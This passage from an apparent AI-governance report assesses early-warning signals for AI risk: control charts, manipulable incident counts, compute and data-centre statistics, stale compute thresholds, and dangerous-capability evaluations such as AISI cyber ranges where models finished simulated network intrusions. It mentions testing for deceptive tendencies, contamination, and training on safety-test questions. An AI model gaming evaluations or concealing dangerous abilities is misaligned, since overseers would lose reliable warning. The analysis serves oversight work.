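German and colleagues point out that a signal with low sensitivity can still reveal a trend, as long as its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. If a database always contains a tenth of all incidents, a doubling of its reports means that incidents have doubled. But if journalists have become twice as interested in AI, reports may double without any increase in incidents. Investigators of a suspected outbreak often begin by looking for such changes in awareness, testing or reporting methods.

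Exposure figures also need to be counted the same way over time. If a chatbot's operator changes how it counts conversations, the rate of harm will appear to change even if the risk has not.

### Control charts

A control chart, a tool from industrial quality control, is a rule for deciding whether a rise in a series is more than noise. *Statistical Process Control*, a university course (Bourazas, 2026), explains two common designs. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single reading is far from normal, typically by three standard deviations. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up deviations over time, so it can detect a small rise that lasts.

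After each reading, the CUSUM chart updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is the amount by which the reading exceeds its normal level, and *k* is an allowance equal to half the rise the user wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, *h*. When readings are normal, subtracting *k* pulls the total back towards zero. The total never goes below zero, so a quiet month cannot cancel out a later rise.

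Suppose the operator of a chatbot normally receives 100 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and wants to detect a lasting rise to 110. The allowance is then 5. Four days with 112, 108, 103 and 115 complaints would bring the total to 7, 10, 8 and then 18. With a threshold of 51, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 1,000 days. If complaints have risen to 110 a day, the total grows by an average of five a day and passes the threshold after about ten days.

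The table below shows the trade-off for a rise of one standard deviation. The thresholds come from Bourazas's course, and the detection times follow from an approximation in the same course.

| Threshold *h* (standard deviations) | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to detect the rise | With daily data | With quarterly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.85 | 100 | 6 | 6 days | 18 months |
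| 3.50 | 200 | 7 | 7 days | 21 months |
| 4.39 | 500 | 9 | 9 days | 27 months |
| 5.07 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 days | 30 months |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth delays detection by only four readings. With daily data that is four days, which is acceptable for most decisions, but with quarterly data it is a year. This delay is part of latency, because the decision-maker cannot see the rise until the chart detects it. Quarterly data may therefore be fast enough to show a single large event but far too slow to show a modest change in a rate.

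A Shewhart chart with an upper limit of three standard deviations would need about 44 readings to detect the same rise. It is better at catching sudden jumps, and would detect a rise of four standard deviations on the first reading about five times in six. Users often run both charts together.

Real data will usually give worse results than the table. The chart with a threshold of 3.50 takes about 56 readings to detect a rise of only a quarter of a standard deviation. The figures also assume that each reading is independent of the one before, but one news story can push up complaints for several days. Bourazas shows that with moderately correlated readings, a chart designed to give one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in 38. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern and chart only the departures from it. False alarms also add up across charts. A team that watches 20 daily series,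 each with a chart set to give one false alarm in 200 readings, should expect one every ten days even if the readings are independent.

### Manipulability

To judge how easily someone could manipulate a signal, a team should find out who produces it and what they would gain by changing it. The team should also estimate how hard it would be to fake or hide data, and check whether an independent source would reveal the manipulation.

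A developer's monthly count of the accounts it has banned for misuse is easy to manipulate. The developer produces the count itself and could gain from moving it in either direction, since a low figure suggests a safe product and a high one suggests vigilance. It could easily change its rule for bans, and outsiders could check the count only against whatever victims and security firms happened to report. The developer may well report the count honestly, but a regulator would be unwise to base a penalty on it.

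Basing a penalty on a signal can itself make the signal less reliable. The best-known statement of this problem comes from Goodhart's (1984) *Problems of Monetary Management*, which examined the troubled results of a new approach to monetary policy that the British authorities adopted in 1971. The Bank of England had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, and argued from this that it could control the money supply through interest rates, without direct limits on bank lending. Within about two years, the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money the Bank preferred. One likely reason is that banks, freed from the limits, had begun competing for deposits by offering much higher interest.

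Goodhart's law began as a half-serious remark in a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. The original version, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), held that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once the authorities try to use it as a means of control. This can happen even if nobody cheats. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a genuine regularity can still depend heavily on the institutions of its time, and that the authorities may change those institutions when they act on it.

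Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a social statistic counts in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to measure. In the 1970s, Campbell pointed to police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some delayed recording a complaint until they had solved the case. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed.

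In another of Campbell's examples, contractors who taught disadvantaged pupils in Texarkana were paid according to the pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test, and an outside evaluator discovered this. An AI developer that trained a model on the questions in a safety evaluation would be doing much the same.

Both laws pose a problem for early warning, because a signal is useful only if it affects decisions. Once a trigger depends on a signal, someone may have a reason to manipulate it, so the signal's past record will probably overstate how well it will work. A partial defence is to keep a second signal, from a different source, that no trigger depends on. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the election results, although the census had far fewer safeguards. He attributed this to the fact that votes had always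 decided who got jobs and money, while until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census.

A signal needs different defences against inflation and suppression. A rival, or an investor betting against a developer's shares, might inflate an incident count by filing false reports. This lowers precision, but investigators can examine each false report. The developer might suppress the count by defining incidents narrowly or by paying victims to keep quiet. This lowers sensitivity and may leave nothing in the database to examine, so the main defence is an independent source. The incentives are reversed for a safety score, which the developer gains by inflating.

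In the Grok case, outsiders could fill the gap in X's risk reports because Grok posted its sexualised images publicly. If it had made them in private chats, the best evidence would have been in the company's logs.

Delay is a milder form of suppression and is easy to excuse. A company that holds back a report for two days, so that it just misses a quarterly publication, adds about three months to the latency without hiding anything permanently.

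### A scoring sheet

German and colleagues judge a surveillance system by nine attributes: simplicity, flexibility, data quality, acceptability (whether people are willing to take part), sensitivity, precision, representativeness, timeliness and stability. They warn that improving one attribute can harm another. In one study, health departments that actively sought cases found more of them but did not find them sooner.

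They also recommend recording what a system costs and what people do with its data. In 1983, a scheme in Kentucky that actively asked for reports of hepatitis A cost $4,299 in staff time and telephone bills. It found nine cases that the usual system would have missed, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more, at a cost of about $600 per case prevented.

The CDC list has no separate entry for manipulability, perhaps because a doctor rarely gains by misreporting an infection. AI developers have much more at stake, so the sheet below gives manipulability four rows. It leaves out simplicity and flexibility, which matter more for running a whole system than for choosing a signal.

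A team should fill in one sheet for each pairing of a signal with a decision, starting with the name of the decision-maker and the estimated times. The invented fraud series, for example, scores 1 on the first row if the warning window is 120 days and 0 if it is 30. The team should not add the scores together, because accuracy can't make up for a signal arriving too late. A 0 on the first row rules the signal out for that decision, and a 0 on any other row shows what the team needs to fix or cover with another signal. In the precision row, *C*/*H* is again the cost of the step divided by the harm it would prevent.

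| Aspect | Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Do latency, decision time and effect time fit inside the warning window? | Not even on average | On average | Even at worst |
| Timing | What share of events is in the first published figure? | Unknown | Known, but varies | Known and steady |
| Noise | What share of real events raises an alarm? | No independent estimate | Estimated, but varies | Estimated and steady |
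| Noise | Is precision higher than *C*/*H*? | No, or unknown | Only after a second check | Yes |
| Noise | Is there a measure of exposure? | None | Rough substitute | Consistent count |
| Noise | Whom does the signal leave out? | Unknown, or people at high risk | Known groups, and the team can adjust | No important group |
| Manipulability | Who produces the signal? | A party that gains by moving it | The same, with an outside audit | A party with no stake |
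| Manipulability | What would faking data cost? | Almost nothing | Some money or effort | A lot, with exposure likely |
| Manipulability | What would hiding data cost? | Almost nothing | Some money or effort | A lot, with exposure likely |
| Manipulability | Would an independent source expose a change? | No | Yes, but after the warning window | Yes, within the window |
| Supply | Will the data keep coming? | One supplier can stop at will | Several volunteers supply them | A law or contract requires them |

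## Compute and investment statistics

Before a company can release a new AI model, it has to obtain, house, power and pay for chips. Each step leaves traces that outsiders can count, often long before anyone uses the model. "Compute", the field's word for computing resources, can mean the speed of a set of chips or the total number of operations used to train a model.

### The figures and their latency

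Chip sales and data centre capacity show how much hardware exists. Power contracts and capital spending (what firms spend on buildings and equipment) show how much more is coming. Revenue reflects how much customers pay for AI. Of these figures, only training compute describes a particular model.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The conversion ignores memory and the links between chips, which can matter a great deal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Our latest work* that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

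Listed companies report spending and revenue to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Long-standing rules give large companies 40 days to file after each of the first three quarters and 60 days after the end of the year. Money that a firm spends on the first day of a quarter may therefore go unreported for about 130 days, or 150 in the last quarter. Private companies do not have to report, so outsiders have to estimate their finances. On 18 November, for example, Epoch AI put Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion.

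Power contracts and building permits appear earlier, because a site needs a grid connection before it can run. But they are noisy, since a developer may apply in several places and build in only one.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. The usual estimate, in operations, is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Leading developers now rarely publish either number, so analysts often have to work from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

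Regulators can require developers to report training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the stricter "systemic risk" tier by default once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

| Figure | Source | Latency |
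|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, large listed firms | US quarterly filings | 40 to 130 days; 60 to 150 in the last quarter |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Epoch AI's estimate | 49 to 140 days |
| Capacity of one Chinese data centre (Horinger) | Satellite images | 80 to 178 days |
| Training compute, for the Commission | Provider's notice | At most 14 days |
| Training compute, for the public | Estimates from published details | Usually after release |

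### Measuring a data centre from above

The Horinger figures come from Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the campus's capacity from commercial satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can draw.

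The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. The analysts excluded one zone because it has so few cooling towers that its buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones could together supply 286 megawatts to their computers. To find out which were running, the analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that moving fan blades leave in the images. Three showed signs of operation.

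The images do not show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales over time and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to roughly 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

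The interval is wide but hardly affects the comparison. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 12 per cent of its capacity. The chip count is a bigger weakness because it relies on sales estimates and an assumed delay, and nobody can check either from the air.

The site's record in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also shows how the latency arises. An image from 12 May 2026 showed the third building unfinished, and one from 18 August showed it running. Epoch AI published its comparison on 6 November, 80 to 178 days after the building started running. More frequent images would narrow that range, but the record contains only seven in high resolution.

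### Long lead, little detail

A latency of several months matters less when construction takes years. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Another building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to start running in February 2028. Readers of the November report had about 15 months' notice of that expected start.

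Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, count compute and investment trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value. Compute follows hardware economics, and investors are risking their own money. The trends have also been fairly steady. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single AI data centre has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

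These statistics do not show which harms will occur. The same chips can be used to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. The company behind Grok owned Colossus 1, which was the world's largest AI data centre for much of the year before the scandal over sexualised images. Analysts had watched that site closely, but they could not have predicted from its chip count that Grok would sexualise photographs of women.

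The figures are useful, even as a guide to scale, only if planners believe them. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He reports that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

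Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may prove too high. Annualised revenue also exaggerates any temporary surge, because it scales a short period up to a full year. Still, a ministry that had planned around the superforecasters' figure would have been at least five months behind by the summer. Todd attributes part of the error in his own early forecasts to uncertainty over whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which often led him to place his estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one.

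### How a compute threshold goes stale

Legislators like training compute because it turns a vague idea, "the most powerful models", into a number. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses this law to decide which countries host a leading developer. France and Canada have none by that test, because published estimates put the models of Mistral and Cohere below the threshold.

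A fixed number ages because developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. If a capability needs *C* operations today, then after *t* months it needs

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8.4).

At this rate, a capability that first required 10²⁵ operations would need 3.7 × 10²⁴ (37 per cent) after one year and 1.4 × 10²⁴ (14 per cent) after two. In December 2026, a developer would need only a tenth of the computation to match a model that had just reached the EU's threshold when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and would not have to notify the Commission.

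Estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher rate. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then averages the slopes using subjective weights.

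| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | Estimate cited by Tadepalli | 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | Upper part of Epoch AI's range | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The 60-fold figure measures how quickly followers catch up, and followers can learn from a leader's published methods and its model's answers. It is therefore a poor measure of how fast leaders improve, but it may be more relevant to a regulator worried about who will get a dangerous capability next.

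Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of neural network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes helped large models far more than small ones. If the next gain also comes as a jump, a threshold could stay useful for years and then become obsolete within months.

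Better measurement of this rate would help in forecasting whether AI progress will accelerate, as well as in setting thresholds. Tadepalli models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or human researchers. Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

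The compute used to train leading models keeps rising further above the threshold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that training compute for the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a leading developer would go from 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. It also misses new models that reach the capabilities it was meant to catch with less compute. Raising the threshold would exclude the unexceptional models but miss more of the efficient ones.

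### Training efficiency is not the price of AI

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

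This is the cost of running a finished model, which also falls when chips improve or competition cuts profit margins. Roodman and Bye found the steepest falls just after a model first reached a given score, when its developer could briefly charge a premium. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separately estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold. A legislator who used the 13-fold figure to update a training threshold would lower it from 10²⁵ to 5.9 × 10²² after two years, about 23 times too low by the estimate Tadepalli cites.

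Price matters for misuse because it limits how many people can afford to run a fraud or a hacking campaign with AI. But what buyers pay may not follow the benchmark. Zhu (2026) calculated in *The Price of Intelligence* that the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell by about half each year, while the price of a completed task stopped falling. Newer models "reason" at length before they answer, and the cost of the extra tokens outweighed the savings from the lower rate.

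### Computation after pretraining, and distillation

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining through post-training, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have put the older model first.

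The EU and California both count post-training towards their thresholds, but not the computation that a finished model uses to answer a question. A model often does better when it has longer to work, so two customers can get quite different abilities from the same model, depending on how much they spend.

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, weakens the threshold further. The new model's total excludes the operations used to train the original, so a small developer can stay well below the threshold and acquire much of a leading model's ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures of performance. If the same holds for dangerous abilities, governments have a year or less between the first model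 with such an ability and open models that people can run at home with the same ability, much less than the three years the EU needed to pass its AI Act.

### The case for a first filter

Despite these faults, training compute has an advantage over any test of the model, because the developer knows the figure before the model is finished. The developer can also document the figure from its own logs and bills, and using it doesn't require agreement on what counts as dangerous. A high threshold spares universities and small firms the cost of compliance.

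Such a number works best as the first stage of a two-stage alarm. Crossing the threshold should lead to a low-burden step, such as a notice and a round of tests, and any restriction should depend on the results. The AI Act roughly follows this design. A provider can argue in its notice that its model does not belong in the stricter tier, and the Commission can place a model there even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

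Lowering the compute threshold every year to keep up with efficiency gains would eventually fail. Ten thousand H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed for the same performance halved every 8.4 months, the equivalent run would take about five hours after five years. By then the threshold would cover many ordinary developers, and officials would have to find dangerous models by other means. The threshold is much more useful for finding the first model with a new ability than for finding the many that follow.

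### Hiding, splitting and inflating

Hardware is hard to fake. To pretend to have a large data centre, a developer would have to pay for the building, power supply and cooling, which make up much of the cost of a real one. Listed companies also risk prosecution if they falsify their accounts.

Compute statistics can miss chips that are deliberately concealed. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Often, though, data are missing because no one has to publish them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ 15-fold, that the biggest tenant files no annual report in the United States, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. It counts over 24 gigawatts of capacity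 across more than 1,000 facilities.

A developer can also split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole, or release a model just below the threshold and let a sister company continue the training. Rules that add up all the training a model has received cover the second case in principle, but a regulator would still have to know that both companies trained the same model.

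Announced figures are the easiest to inflate. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site and switched on part of it. The buildings running at Horinger use 170 megawatts. Yet when Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs that autumn, they found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's computing capacity, and neither was Z.ai's. Either little of the new site was running or their search missed it. Government plans need the same caution. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) notes that China may not produce enough chips to meet the plan's 2028 timeline.

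Investment figures can mislead even when they are accurate. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the same money appears as investment in one set of accounts and as revenue in another.

### Decisions these data can feed

Compute statistics are best suited to decisions about export controls, which take months or years to affect what a country can build and depend on differences large enough to survive noisy data. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output, which implies a much wider gap. Different base years and Nvidia's own growth may explain some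 of the disagreement. On either estimate, selling China a large number of American chips would change its position considerably. The Council calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. A government can stop later shipments but cannot recall chips already delivered, so it needs this evidence before it approves the sale.

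People with different aims can draw opposite policy conclusions from the gap. Someone who fears Chinese military AI will see a reason to keep controls, while someone who wants Chinese developers to depend on American suppliers may see a reason to sell.

Regulators can also use these data to plan staff and budgets. If an agency takes 14 months to win funding and hire people, world computing capacity will have grown about fourfold by the time they start. Planning from today's workload would leave the agency short of staff, although the work will not grow in exact proportion to capacity, since one large model may need no more inspectors than a small one. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. Quarterly figures are available, and an agency could agree in advance to request more staff when, for example, the number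 of models above the threshold doubles.

Third, officials can use these statistics to decide which developers a rule should cover, provided they review the threshold at least once a year and can add models that fall below it.

Compute and investment data do not help with decisions that take hours or weeks. They cannot show an engineer that an update has gone wrong or a regulator that a chatbot is harming children, and a large electricity bill is not evidence of misconduct. The two-week notice under the AI Act is fast enough to inform a decision about a single model, but the Commission learns only that the model is large, so someone still has to test what it can do.

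## Evaluation results

In some evaluations, the tester gives a model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, and records how far it gets. Other evaluations check for tendencies such as deceiving users. Both kinds can produce results before the public has access to the model.

### From checkpoint to publication

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and each evaluation result applies to one checkpoint. Staff run the tests, read the transcripts for errors and cheating, and write an internal report for the managers who decide on release. The public usually learns the results later, from an outside evaluator or from a *system card*, the developer's document on a new model's tests and safeguards.

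How long a result takes to arrive therefore depends on who needs it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published the system card on 17 November, and AISI published its own results on 1 December. OpenAI could have had AISI's findings within days, but the public waited 18 to 21 days, and by then the model was already on sale.

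Reviews of a developer's whole safety case take longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the company's models as of mid-July. The reviews came out 97 and 113 days after 15 July.

A test before release can still come too late to prevent harm inside the company, where staff may have been using the model for weeks. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that OpenAI runs before allowing internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal use.

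Testing after release is useful when a better test appears or when the developer is abroad. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported the British and American governments' joint findings on a Chinese model. If a developer has already published a model's weights, such findings can help defenders prepare but cannot undo the release.

### Early warning evaluations

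No developer tests continuously, so a model could become dangerous between tests. Google DeepMind (2024) proposed "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reaches a critical capability level. At that level, a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One such level in the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations.

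Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computation, data and better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within one such step of the critical level. A model would then trigger the alarm at or below one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the critical level. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold, a sixfold increase takes about nine months.

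The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine its case for accepting the risk. It may also test more often if progress speeds up.

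Crossing an alert threshold leads to closer study and a response plan. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but it also lets the company change a threshold that a model has just crossed. The closer study needs harder tests than the alert does. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, the speaker said that the existing tests were definitely not at the level where radical action would be justified.

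### How large the margin must be

Suppose that a measured capability doubles every *d* months, and that *g* months pass between one test and the results of the next. The gap *g* is the time between tests plus the time for analysis. Over that period the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*), so

alarm level = danger level × 1/2^(*g*/*d*).

In an invented example, a developer measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work. This length doubles every four months, so *d* is 4. The developer tests every six months and needs two months for analysis, so *g* is 8. The capability doubles twice before the next results arrive, so the alarm must be set at one-quarter of the danger level.

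If the danger level is a 40-hour task, the alarm should go off at ten hours. A model that manages nine hours does not set it off, and its successor will manage only 36 hours when the next results arrive, still below the danger level. If the alarm were set at 20 hours, a model could manage 19 hours without setting it off, and its successor would reach 76 hours before anyone saw another result.

This margin ensures only that the alarm comes before the danger. For safeguards to be ready before the danger too, the developer must add its decision time and effect time to *g*. If each is two months, *g* rises to 12 and the alarm level falls to one-eighth of the danger level, or five hours.

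| Gap *g* | Alarm level if capability doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 4 months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 8 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 12 months | 2% | 13% | 35% |

An alarm set at 2 per cent of the danger level would go off for almost any model and soon stop being useful. When capabilities grow that fast, testing more often is better than lowering the alarm threshold further.

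The formula assumes steady growth, but a new training method or better software tools could produce a jump. Success rates on long tasks can also jump without any sudden change in the underlying skill. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 3 per cent of its attacks. At 95 per cent it completes 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent it completes 52 per cent. An alarm based on completed attacks would give much less notice than one based on individual steps.

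### The UK's cyber ranges in 2026

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average number of steps rose by just over a third, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to 30%.

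OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview then succeeded six times out of ten and also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

AISI built harder cyber ranges. Zero Energy, its hardest so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run.

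| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An alarm set to go off when a model succeeded in a quarter of runs, or at any other success rate, would have given no advance warning on this range. Success went from zero to 100 per cent between GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, which it released before November. AISI had taken five months to design, build and secure the range and had expected it to last much longer. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows 2.4-fold in the five months spent building a test.

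The jump may have been smaller than it looks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. No security team was defending the network. AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from the two. But AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year, and a developer that relied on steady growth in hacking ability would have needed a much larger margin than one based on its past data.

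Tests with several levels of difficulty can reveal smaller advances. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on "Easy" challenges, from 15 to 30 on "Medium" and from 17 to 39 on "Hard". Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge, so that level could still show the next advance. The labels are a rough guide at best, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

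### When a test stops informing

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

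A model twice as good as GPT-6 Astra could hardly score higher on that tier. Zero Energy now has the same limitation, although it can still show whether attacks are getting faster and cheaper. A saturated test is still useful for measuring less capable models. If Zero Energy represents a dangerous level of ability, regulators will want to know when the first freely downloadable model beats it.

### Weak elicitation, contamination and small samples

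*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers who give a model too little time or poor tools will underestimate its ability, while attackers may spend months finding better methods. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". If testers elicit only half of a model's ability, the alarm threshold in the invented example must fall from one-quarter of the danger level to one-eighth.

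*Contamination* occurs when test questions or answers end up in the training data, which raises scores. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination in widely used tests, and recommend private questions and tests that change every month. Weak elicitation lowers scores, but testers can't assume that the two errors will cancel out.

Small samples add random error. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their true success rates are 7 to 65 per cent and 26 to 88 per cent, so the improvement might have been due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's record is much stronger evidence of ability, because 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if its true success rate on that range were below about 78 per cent.

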